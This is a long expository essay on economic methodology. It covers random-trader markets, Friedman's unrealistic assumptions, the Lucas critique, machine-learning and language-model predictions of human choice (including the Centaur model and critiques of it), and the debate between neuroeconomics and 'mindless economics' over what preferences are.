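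The rules of the auction explain much of this. Suppose a seller has one item, which cost nothing, and sells it to the higher of two bidders, who each bid a random amount between 0 and what the item is worth to them. The first bidder values it at 100. If the second values it at 10, the item goes to the wrong person only 5% of the time, and each mistake wastes 90. If the second values it at 90, mistakes happen 45% of the time but waste only 10. The average loss is 4.5 in both cases, and no value for the second bidder makes it more than 12.5. Sunder reports that even with an unlimited number of rival bidders, random bidding achieves at least 75% of the possible gain on average, and that letting sellers make random asks as well raises this minimum to 81%.

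### Where the random traders fail

These results are less general than they first appeared. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from the predicted one when supply and demand are asymmetric. In an extreme case with invented numbers, ten sellers each have a unit that costs them $50, and five buyers each value a unit at $100. Because sellers outnumber buyers, competition should push the price down to $50. But random sellers ask for anything from $50 to $200, so the average price must be above $50. If trading goes on for long enough, every buyer still gets a unit, so the market is perfectly efficient even though the price is wrong. Cliff and Bruten gave their own programs an elementary form of machine learning, and the results came significantly closer to those of human traders.

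Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, explain why the prices of random trading programs had seemed to converge. Buyers who value the good most and sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and leave the market, which narrows the range of possible prices. In one of their examples, the first trade can happen at any price from 30 to 140, while the last has to be between 55 and 65. They designed a market without this narrowing by passing each used opportunity to buy or sell on to another trader, so the best opportunities never ran out. Prices still converged on the predicted level with human traders, who hadn't been told that opportunities were recycled, but not with the random programs.

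Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, doubt that prices converged even in the original design. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They also object to Gode and Sunder calling the ban on losses a budget constraint. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what that is. The ban therefore describes the traders, who all refuse to trade at a loss. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the market was no longer efficient.

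I think this objection succeeds, and Sunder's own later conclusion is more modest: a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough.

The traders don't have to maximise anything, but they have to know what a unit is worth to them and refuse to pay more. The tempted Maya and the misinformed Maya both break that rule every evening, because each packet leaves them worse off by 2. A cigarette market could run under all the rules of the auction and still sell packets to people who would be better off without them.

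Gode and Sunder could measure efficiency only because they had assigned the values themselves. In an ordinary market, economists have to infer values from what people buy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) that if random buyers produce the same demand curve as careful ones, the curve is not evidence of what anybody values. Becker meant to defend standard theory against critics of its psychology, but his argument defends only the theory's predictions about sales and leaves its claims about welfare unsupported.

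### Looking under the bonnet

Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited information and limited ability to calculate, replied to Friedman in 1963. He separated three claims: that managers want to maximise profit, that they can work out how to do it, and that actual prices and quantities are the ones that maximise profit. Simon objected that Friedman was using the third claim to excuse the falsity of the first two, even though nobody had directly observed whether firms' prices and quantities maximised profit, while anyone could study managers and see that they couldn't do the calculations. He regarded unrealistic assumptions as a necessary evil, tolerable because a theory's conclusions will be about right when its assumptions are close enough to the truth. Scientists therefore have a reason to check how close the assumptions are.

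Gode and Sunder's programs complicate Simon's advice. The programs are far from maximising, yet the market they trade in is almost perfectly efficient, so a large error in an assumption does not always produce a large error in the conclusion. Checking the assumptions shows where a theory might fail, but finding out whether it does takes further work.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a related point in his essay *Why Look Under the Hood?* by comparing a theory to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. A mechanic's report on the engine is still useful, because the buyer has only driven the car round the block and wants to know how it will run next winter. He wouldn't need the report if he could see every journey the car would ever make. Economists are in the same position when they have checked some of a theory's predictions and want to rely on others.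 Knowing the theory's assumptions also helps them fix it if its predictions fail.

Friedman's partial answer was that a theory of business can ignore the colour of managers' eyes but not the size of their costs, and that only predictions can show which omissions matter. But a mechanic has learned from other cars which parts matter, and economists can learn from other markets which assumptions do. Friedman accepted something close to this. He allowed that if an assumption helps explain one class of facts, that is indirect evidence for a theory that uses it to explain another.

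Most readers take Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who regards theories as tools for making predictions. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, explains that an instrumentalist doesn't ask whether a theory is true, just as no one asks whether a pair of scissors is true, though he thinks the dispute over this label is misguided. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds a realist argument in the same essay. On his reading, false assumptions set aside minor influences so that economists can study a major one. For example, the formula for a falling ball falsely assumes a vacuum, but it describes the effect of gravity, which is real.

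Mäki's reading exposes a flaw in Friedman's comparison between the vacuum and profit maximisation. The desire for profit corresponds to gravity, the force that the theory is about. The vacuum corresponds to the assumption that managers want nothing else. A theory can still work if that assumption is false, just as the formula still works in a little air. But if managers didn't seek profit at all, something else would have to push firms to the same result. Friedman proposed competition, and Mäki agrees with an earlier critic, Tjalling Koopmans, that economists who rely on it should explain how it works. Friedman's example of leaves shows why, because their search for sunlight is not a real force. The prediction works because of how leaves grow, and a botanist would have to study that growth to find out when the prediction will fail.

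### When the policy changes

Friedman gave an example of such a failure from the cigarette industry. To predict how a permanent tax rise would affect retail prices, he proposed treating the manufacturers as if they were in perfect competition, all making the same product and none able to influence its price. The same assumption would have been misleading about price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal maximum price held, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but production increased substantially. Friedman attributed this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. He added that economists would doubtless have recognised this in advance. If so, they could have done it only by thinking about what the manufacturers wanted.

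Robert Lucas turned this kind of problem into a general criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. Governments were comparing policies using large statistical models, built mostly from relations fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that these relations depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy. A new policy can therefore change the relations used to predict its effects.

Take an invented economy in which, with everything in per cent,

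unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Employers hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, because the wages they have already agreed become cheap. For years inflation varies around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. A statistician who knows nothing about expectations sees unemployment of 6% when inflation is 2%, and 5% when it is 4%. She fits the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

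which matches the record perfectly. The government then decides to keep inflation at 6%, for which the line predicts unemployment of 4%. That is what happens at first. But once people expect inflation of 6%, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6%. The line stops working because the government has acted on it.

In a lecture published in 1968, Friedman himself had made this argument about inflation and unemployment by considering what workers and employers want and expect. When the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s, many economists thought he had been right.

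Lucas concluded that economists should build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This brings motives back into the theory, but it helps only if the theory describes them correctly. If people follow habits that a new policy disrupts, a model of perfectly rational consumers may fail just as the fitted line did. Researchers have since tested how well theories of choice and patterns learned from data carry over to new settings.

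### When motives can be left out

An economist can safely ignore motives when a constraint or selection process produces the result whatever people want, and will keep working the same way. A cigarette tax partly meets this condition. It reduces what smokers can afford, so Becker's argument gives some reason to expect sales to fall, whichever kind of Maya is most common. The argument is less useful for predicting how much they will fall. Random buyers spend the same total on a good whatever it costs, so a 10% price rise would cut their purchases by about 9%. Stigler and Becker needed a theory of addiction to predict that addicts would respond relatively little.

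Econlib's article notes that Becker's defence works only for constraints that directly change what people can choose. A warning label doesn't meet that condition, because it changes neither smokers' incomes nor prices. To predict its effect on sales, an economist needs to know how many smokers are misinformed.

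## Do theories of choice predict better than patterns learned from data?

Becker's argument predicts how a crowd of random buyers will respond to prices, but not what any one of them will choose. To predict one person's choices, an economist can start from a theory of how people choose, or a statistician can have a flexible program find patterns in past choices. Researchers have compared the two approaches directly, mostly on choices between gambles, where theories are well developed and experiments are cheap.

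### Completeness

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare them. Someone who correctly calls 55% of a share's rises and falls has done very well, while an astronomer with the same record for the planets has failed. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore proposed a measure called completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a theory captures:

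completeness = (error of naive guess − error of theory) ÷ (error of naive guess − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is rarely zero, because people answer the same question differently. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table of the average answer to each question in one part of the data, which they use to predict the answers in the rest. The table contains no theory, but with enough answers to each question, no rule that gives everyone the same prediction can do much better.

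*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. The students gave a certainty equivalent for each of 50 gambles with two possible outcomes, meaning the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the gamble. The naive guess was the gamble's average payout.

| | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
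| Average payout (naive guess) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. The utility curve that best fitted the students was almost a straight line, so the theory's predictions hardly differed from the naive guess. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, people can also distort the probabilities. With the values fitted to the students, a 5% chance counts as roughly 10%, and an even chance as one in three. Someone who weighs chances this way might buy a lottery ticket but turn down a fair bet on a coin.

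Prospect theory scores 95% because it removed 36.43 of the 38.23 points of removable error. But the score measures how well it predicts the average answer, and individual students still differed a great deal. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lookup table's error fell to about 55. Knowing a little about who was choosing therefore reduced error much more than a perfect theory of the average student would have.

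Theories of other behaviour are less complete. When people were asked to invent a series of coin tosses, the better of two theories captured only 14% of the achievable improvement in predicting the eighth toss from the first seven. Both theories assume that people expect heads and tails to even out. A cruder table, which recorded only how many of the first seven tosses were heads, captured 59%.

A theory can also score well by being vague. If it can fit nearly any pattern of behaviour, its fit to real people is weak evidence for it, so Fudenberg and Liang (2020) also measure restrictiveness by testing how well a theory can fit arbitrary patterns. Prospect theory's 95% is somewhat less impressive in this light, since the theory can approximate many possible patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles, as Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) note in *The Transfer Performance of Economic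 Models*. A newer measure, in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), averages the error over all the predictions a theory allows instead of scoring only the best-fitting one, so a theory that allows many bad predictions scores lower.

### Almost ten thousand gambles

A lookup table works only when many people answer the same few questions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. This was more than 30 times as many problems as in the largest earlier set. They trained neural networks to predict what proportion of people would choose each gamble.

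Some of the networks incorporated theories of choice. The most constrained could learn any curve relating money to utility, but had to combine utilities with probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Another could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. A less constrained network could value a gamble in any way, as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble on offer. The last had no constraints and took both gambles as input together.

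Theories written by people predicted better than the networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, but the networks overtook them as the data grew. The network that learned its own utility curve needed only a quarter of the data to beat every curve that theorists had proposed, although its curve had much the same shape as theirs. With all the data, the unconstrained network did best. It correctly identified the more popular gamble in 84.8% of new problems, compared with 82.3% for the network built on prospect theory and 81.4% for the one built on expected utility.

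The unconstrained network's main advantage was that it could allow for context. How much people value a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with, which most classic theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues examined where the simpler theories fell short and designed a new model, called a mixture of theories. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two ways of handling probabilities, one that uses them as stated and one that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much weight each curve and each way of handling probabilities gets. If one gamble is worse than the other in every outcome, the model bypasses these steps and predicts that a fixed proportion of people will choose the worse one.

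The mixture predicted new problems about as well as the unconstrained network (84.2% on the same measure) and needed less data. People can plot its four curves and recognise them from older theories, though the networks that blend them are harder to interpret. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants, which gave an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory. The gain for individuals was therefore also modest.

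### New people and new gambles

The new problems in that experiment came from the same range as the training problems. Andrews and colleagues tested what happens when the range changes. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers and compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black-box methods, which have no economic theory built in. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression gives the most weight to similar past cases.

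When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same group, both black boxes predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's errors were 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's were 21% larger.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the test group itself. Of these ratios, 90% fell between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often did about as well as prospect theory, but its failures were much worse.

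In one of the papers, groups in 30 countries were offered nearly the same 27 gambles. When Andrews and colleagues used only those groups, the black boxes transferred to new people about as well as the theories did. The black boxes did worse when the gambles changed. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. An economist can fit a utility curve to that answer, and a decision tree can learn to predict 3. The person is then offered a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 10, which they value at 11. The fitted curve predicts just under 11. The tree was trained on only the first gamble, so it still predicts 3, although the person cannot get less than 10.

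The forest did worst when it was trained on groups whose gambles all had the same two prizes. Maya's purchases are similarly limited data, because she pays the same price every evening. A forest trained on them would predict that she will buy at any price. An economist would at least expect her to stop buying if a tax were high enough, but couldn't tell from her purchases how high it would have to be.

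A theory can be useful in this way without being accurate. Expected utility was clearly less accurate than the forest within groups, yet it too avoided the forest's worst failures in new ones. Its advantage came from basic assumptions, such as that a bigger prize is worth more, which many different accounts of what goes on in people's heads would share. Black boxes can also start with broader information than the forest had. A random forest begins with no knowledge of people, and the gap shrank when Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on three groups instead of one.

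### Centaur

A language model starts with a great deal of such knowledge because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. To exploit this, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on the results of 160 psychological experiments, which they wrote out in ordinary language. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

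Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices these participants made (a geometric mean, calculated from the study's scores). The average was 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

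Binz and colleagues also altered the tasks. In one well-known experiment, participants fly spaceships to distant planets to look for treasure. Centaur had trained on that version, and was then tested on one about magic carpets. It assigned an average probability of 60% to the choices participants made, against 54% for a specialised model. In another test, participants had three options, while the most similar experiment in the training data had two. Centaur's figure was 66%, and the specialised model's was 38%, barely better than the 33% from guessing. Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of the training data, but Centaur still predicted participants' answers better than Llama did. They had no specialised model to compare it with on that subject.

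The specialised models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Each had to use the same parameters for all participants, and for the altered tasks Binz and colleagues took those parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions for that person.

In a separate case study, Binz and colleagues fitted explicit models to each participant's choices, and one of the models matched Centaur. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1, another language model, produced the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. There, people had sided with a more reliable expert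 against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better), while the first formula had scored 181.7. Peterson and colleagues had used their unconstrained network similarly, to find regularities that people could then write down.

### An instruction to press J

Critics have questioned whether Centaur predicts well for the right reasons. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the description of what each participant saw and did. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. In the third, they deleted everything except the participant's sequence of key presses.

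Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions and when it was told to press J. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the tasks and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. They report that an earlier study by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur kept its lead when the instructions lacked crucial information.

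The order to press J is weaker evidence than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the text after the order describes a person who plainly isn't obeying it. Anyone asked to guess that person's next key press would soon ignore the order too. The test with key presses alone is more damaging because it shows that, on some tasks, Centaur can predict better than a psychological theory without being given the options the person is choosing between. Beating the theory is therefore not evidence that Centaur has learned how people weigh their options. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text in every case, so it does use some of the information about the task.

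Other critics tested whether Centaur behaves like a human participant. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. It could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed, according to a news report in Science (2025). Even a simple theory of memory would include a limit on how many digits people can hold in mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, though he notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to a unified model of cognition before publication.

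Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Binz had earlier defended Centaur in The New York Times (2025) by citing an experiment with simple strategy games. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35%, and human observers show the same difference. Binz took this as a sign that Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. The result suggests that the patterns it learned are distinctively human, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur gets them from understanding the task.

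A more recent language model, Chiron, brings back some explicit psychology. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it to score people on 109 psychological traits and states, such as extraversion and anxiety, and to predict their answers and choices. Its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 50%, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose language models. Those models lacked Chiron's training on behavioural data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from scoring traits and states.

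### Predicting a mistake

For prediction, explicit structure can partly replace data. Theorists predicted better than networks when there were few gambles to learn from, and also when those gambles were unlike the ones to be predicted. A language model's background knowledge can also partly replace data. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how much by estimating the number of observations a flexible program would need to predict as well as the language model. In a long-running survey of American households, that number was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others.

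Researchers can also combine theory and data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a network first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data. The network priced financial options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. The method allows for the economic model being partly wrong. Pricing options is very different from predicting one person's choices, but theory helped Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories in a similar way.

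None of these tests fully answers Lucas's objection that a new policy can change the patterns themselves. Andrews and colleagues assume that old and new groups are like random draws from the same pool, and they acknowledge that this probably isn't true of the periods before and after a policy change. Centaur was tested on altered tasks, but these were still psychology experiments rather than policy changes.

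Even a perfect forecast would not show which choices were mistakes. The mixture of theories predicts that some people will pick a gamble that is worse in every outcome. Most of us would call that a mistake because we assume people prefer more money to less, but the model would predict just as well if that assumption were false. The students' habit of treating a 5% chance as 10% is harder to judge. Someone might pay 10 for a 5% chance of winning 100 because she misjudges the odds, or because she knows them and enjoys hoping to win. Prospect theory predicts the purchase with the same curve in both cases, but only in the first would she be glad to have the odds explained to her.

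## Is choice the only evidence economics needs?

To find out whether a lottery player misjudges the odds or enjoys hoping to win, an economist could ask her or scan her brain while she decides. In the early 2000s, some economists and neuroscientists began to use brain scans to study choices, and called the work neuroeconomics. One of them, Aldo Rustichini, described it as a revolution.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economic models make no claims about the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. The essay circulated for about three years before its publication in 2008, and most later writers on the question start from it.

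Pesendorfer's *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a slide deck for a talk, illustrates the argument with two statements about risk aversion. One, from neuroeconomists, is that fear drives much risk-averse behaviour and comes largely from the amygdala, a part of the brain. The other, from a finance textbook, defines a risk-averse person as one whose utility curve flattens as wealth rises. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of her winnings, an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25, so she will take a sure 30 over the gamble. She is risk averse by the textbook's definition whether or not she feels fear.

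Gul and Pesendorfer present their view of evidence as a dilemma in a passage that appears in Noahpinion's *“The Case For Mindless Economics”, 10 years on* (2015), a blog post about their essay. If a theory inspired by psychology predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts none, the psychology has added nothing. On this view, psychology may suggest a theory but can't be evidence for or against it.

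This leaves more room for psychology than the word "mindless" suggests. In 1979, David Kreps showed how to define a taste for flexibility using choices alone. Suppose a person has an even chance of winning a lottery, and an expensive car is worth 10 to her if she wins and −10 if she doesn't. Committing now to buy the car is worth 0 on average, and so is committing not to. Waiting to decide is worth 5, so she will pay to keep both options. Temptation can instead make a person want fewer options. In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 theory, a diner who fears he will crave a hamburger at lunchtime goes to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid having the option. Maya's box is another example, since only the tempted Maya would take it.

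The slides also include a case where the psychology makes no difference to which choices a theory allows. Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people feel losses relative to what they expected to have, and that these feelings affect what they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that, for a finite set of options, this theory allows exactly the same choices as a much simpler one, in which a person can compare any two options but may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, the two theories have the same content. But Köszegi and Rabin regard the pain of giving up a mug as a real experience, and as part of what their theory is about.

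### A prediction from brain scans

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer objected that part of the argument merely defines economics as the study of choices, and nobody can debate a definition. He assumed that economists want to predict important choices and say something about welfare, and asked whether choices are enough evidence for that. New products are one difficulty. A regulator deciding whether to permit a genetically engineered food has no record of anyone buying it, and purchases of older foods may be a poor guide.

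Another problem with relying on choices alone is that theorists can invent explanations faster than experimenters can test them. Suppose one deck has ten red cards and ten black ones, and another has twenty cards in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known deck, whether they have to bet on red or black. No estimate of the odds explains this, because the unknown deck can't be both less than half red and less than half black. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, and Camerer counted about a dozen theories that fit it. Working out and testing what each one implies for insurance or share prices takes years. He proposed taking a theory more seriously if it also fits what scientists know about the brain.

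That would save work, but somebody would first have to add a claim about the brain to each theory. If the brain turned out to work differently, Gul and Pesendorfer could say that the scans had refuted only that claim.

Camerer's best case answers a more specific challenge. Gul and Pesendorfer had written that neuroeconomists had no example of using brain imaging to observe a number that describes someone's choices, such as their degree of risk aversion. Hsu, Bhatt and colleagues (2005), in *Neural Systems Responding to Degrees of Uncertainty in Human Decision-Making*, had scanned 16 Caltech students while they chose between sure sums of money and bets. Some bets were on decks with a known mixture of cards and others on decks with an unknown one. In other rounds, the students bet on the answers to factual questions or against an opponent who might know more than they did. From each student's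 choices, Hsu and colleagues estimated a number, γ, for how the student treated unknown odds:

weight given to a chance p = p^γ

They assumed that p was one half whenever the odds were unknown. A student with a γ of 1 gives that chance its full weight of 50%. A γ of 1.23 lowers the weight to about 43%, which makes the student averse to ambiguity, and a γ of 0.85 raises it to about 55%.

Students who were less averse to ambiguity had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Camerer reports that extending this relationship to a person with no activity there gave a predicted γ of 0.85. Hsu and colleagues also tested five patients with damage to the region, who chose between a bet worth 100 points on an unknown deck and sure amounts from 15 to 60 points. Their choices gave a γ of 0.82, compared with 1.23 for seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

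The match between 0.85 and 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks. The five patients made only 25 of these choices between them, for points instead of money, and Hsu and colleagues had to pool the answers to get an estimate. When they recalculated it 100 times with randomly redrawn sets of the patients, the average was 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.28. Even if 0.85 were exactly right, an estimate that variable would land within 0.03 of it only about one time in twelve. A forecast of 1, meaning indifference to ambiguity, would also have fitted the data fairly well. Hsu and colleagues put more weight on the difference between the two groups of patients, which was statistically significant.

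Still, the study is the kind of example Gul and Pesendorfer thought didn't exist. It used brain activity in one group to predict a feature of choices in another. But it used choices both to calibrate and to test the prediction, so it fits within one half of their dilemma. It shows that a brain scan can be evidence about what people will choose, but leaves open whether an economic theory is about anything besides choice.

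### Why the missing data matter

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, took a position between the two sides. He wrote a choice as a function of the conditions that economists usually record, such as prices, taxes and income (x), and everything else, including the state of the person's brain (ω):

choice = f(x, ω)

Neuroeconomists try to split f into two steps:

brain activity = Z(x, ω)

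choice = Y(brain activity, x, ω)

An economist studying a cigarette tax wants to know how purchases change with the tax, either on average or for different kinds of smoker. She can usually treat ω as noise. The difference between two accounts of the smoker's brain matters to her only if they predict different responses to the tax. If they do, she can hope to distinguish them using sales figures, without brain scans.

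Bernheim was also unconvinced by Camerer's frequent comparison of the mind to a firm. Economists once treated a firm as a black box that turns labour and capital into goods, and they learned a lot by opening it. Bernheim objected that they opened it because people trade and bargain inside firms, which is what economists study, whereas nobody trades inside a mind. He added that a model of brain circuits has black boxes of its own, nested like Russian dolls, and asked whether good economics requires mastery of string theory.

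Bernheim nevertheless thought neuroeconomics might help, because the sales figures that would settle a question sometimes don't exist and are rarely collected under ideal conditions. He wanted neuroeconomists to specify which economic question a scan could help answer.

Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, make a similar but more general point. They accept that choices could in principle refute any economic model, but no group of researchers can observe every choice in every circumstance. Someone may buy a coat in a sale because the bargain tempts her or because she expects to regret missing it. These two feelings probably depend on different brain processes, even though they lead to the same purchase. If experimenters could use scans to tell them apart, they would know which follow-up test to run first. Brain evidence would then have the modest role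 of saving effort, which is useful when experiments are expensive.

Some questions also can't be answered with one kind of choice data, however much of it there is. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. In the standard formula, the price of an asset is the expected value of m × x, where x is its future payoff and m reflects how much investors value money at that time and in those circumstances. Suppose a share falls from 100 to 90. Investors may still expect a payoff of 100 but value it at 0.9 per unit, or they may value money as before but expect only 90. The price is the same in both cases, but a survey of investors' expectations could help to distinguish them. If the answers also predict later prices, the survey improves the forecast as well as the explanation.

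Whether survey answers count as choices is partly a matter of definition. In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Harrison and Ross (2010) argue that Gul and Pesendorfer draw the boundary arbitrarily. Economists use interest rates, which summarise a process involving many people's decisions, yet Gul and Pesendorfer exclude processes inside one person's skull. Harrison and Ross call this exclusion "mere prejudice" if it is meant as a general principle. Economists estimating how people discount the future get better results when they let discount rates and utility curves differ between people than when they impose one formula on everyone. Such models include some of the process behind a choice, but only as much as the data can support.

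Harrison and Ross are not enthusiastic about brain scans, however. They criticize researchers who studied 26 people deciding what to buy and then announced that economists had been wrong about how consumers weigh costs. A Noahpinion post reached a similar verdict after ten years. It credited psychology with modest but real contributions to economics, mostly by suggesting constraints such as limited attention, but found no comparable success for neuroscience. Gul and Pesendorfer's warning that findings about the brain are hard to translate into economics was therefore better supported than their decision to rule those findings out in advance.

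### A machine that wants a salad

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, asked whether standard economics itself meets Gul and Pesendorfer's standard. He imagined a closed box that selects x when offered x or y. Gul and Pesendorfer treat welfare as synonymous with choice, so an economist who follows them should conclude that whatever is in the box is better off with x. Schipper thinks most economists would withdraw that conclusion if they opened the box and found a machine, because they had assumed that the chooser was a person. To expose this assumption, he retold the story about the vegetarian restaurant with a machine in place of the diner. The new version, in which a machine craves a hamburger but settles for a salad, sounds like science fiction.

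Schipper shows that economists couldn't find out what is in the box by offering it more choices. Three options make seven possible menus, counting those with only one item, and a programmer who knows what a person would choose from each can program a machine to look up the same seven answers. The same method works for any finite number of options. Standard economics therefore relies on at least one belief that choices can't test, namely that it is describing human beings.

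He also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of consistent axioms. For any computer program, one can build a machine that first runs the program to the end and then chooses as the axioms require. The machine satisfies the axioms only if the program stops. A procedure that worked for every such machine could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

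This theorem matters less for economics than the lookup machine does. With seven menus, an economist can offer them all and check the answers. This fails only for a machine that never answers, and people generally do answer. The lookup machine is harder to dismiss because it makes every choice a person would make, yet whether anything is good or bad for it is still an open question. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists decide whom to study before the theory begins, but economists would then be using evidence other than choice to decide whose choices measure welfare.

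### The last apple

A separate objection is that recording a choice requires first deciding what the options were. In a 1993 example from Amartya Sen, a guest at a dinner party is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is a second apple, so it fails the usual tests of consistency, including the one Samuelson proposed.

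The guest's reasoning is sound, because taking an apple deprives somebody else only when it is the last one. An economist can restore consistency by listing "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" as different options. But if economists may redescribe options whenever they like, they can make every option unique to its menu, and then no pattern of choice is inconsistent. To decide which differences to list, they need to know which ones matter to the guest.

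The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows, or assumes, what the chooser believes. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so it would be a mistake to infer that he prefers death to a life with her. In a game, the outcome depends on the other players' moves as well as a player's own, so an economist who infers her ranking of outcomes from her moves has to assume something about what she expected. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's overall comparison of two options, taking into account everything that matters to her. This comparison is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her choices.

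An economist who sees only purchases may be unable to tell the misinformed Maya from a smoker who knows the risk but minds illness less. A smoker who puts her chance of serious illness at 10% and the loss from it at 100 expects to lose 10. So does one who puts the chance at 50% and the loss at 20, and their purchases may be identical. The economist could try to learn their beliefs from other choices, such as bets on how many smokers fall ill, but would then need to assume that each smoker holds the same beliefs in both decisions and combines them with her wants in a known way.

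### What kind of thing is a preference?

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, treat Gul and Pesendorfer's position as a form of behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe patterns of choice. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states. One of several claims they find in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay is that only choices can be evidence for an economic theory. Another is that a theory has no content beyond the choices it predicts, so two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

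Dietrich and List reject the claim that choices are the only evidence economics can use, arguing that no science fixes in advance what may count as evidence. Microscopes and particle detectors let scientists observe things that earlier generations could only guess at, and economists have no reason to refuse a similar improvement. Dietrich and List also reject the claim that economic theory must be only about choices. They point out that archaeologists dig up pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, physicists can't see electrons directly, only the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, and believe in electrons because their best theory needs them. Dietrich and List think economists should believe in preferences for the same reason.

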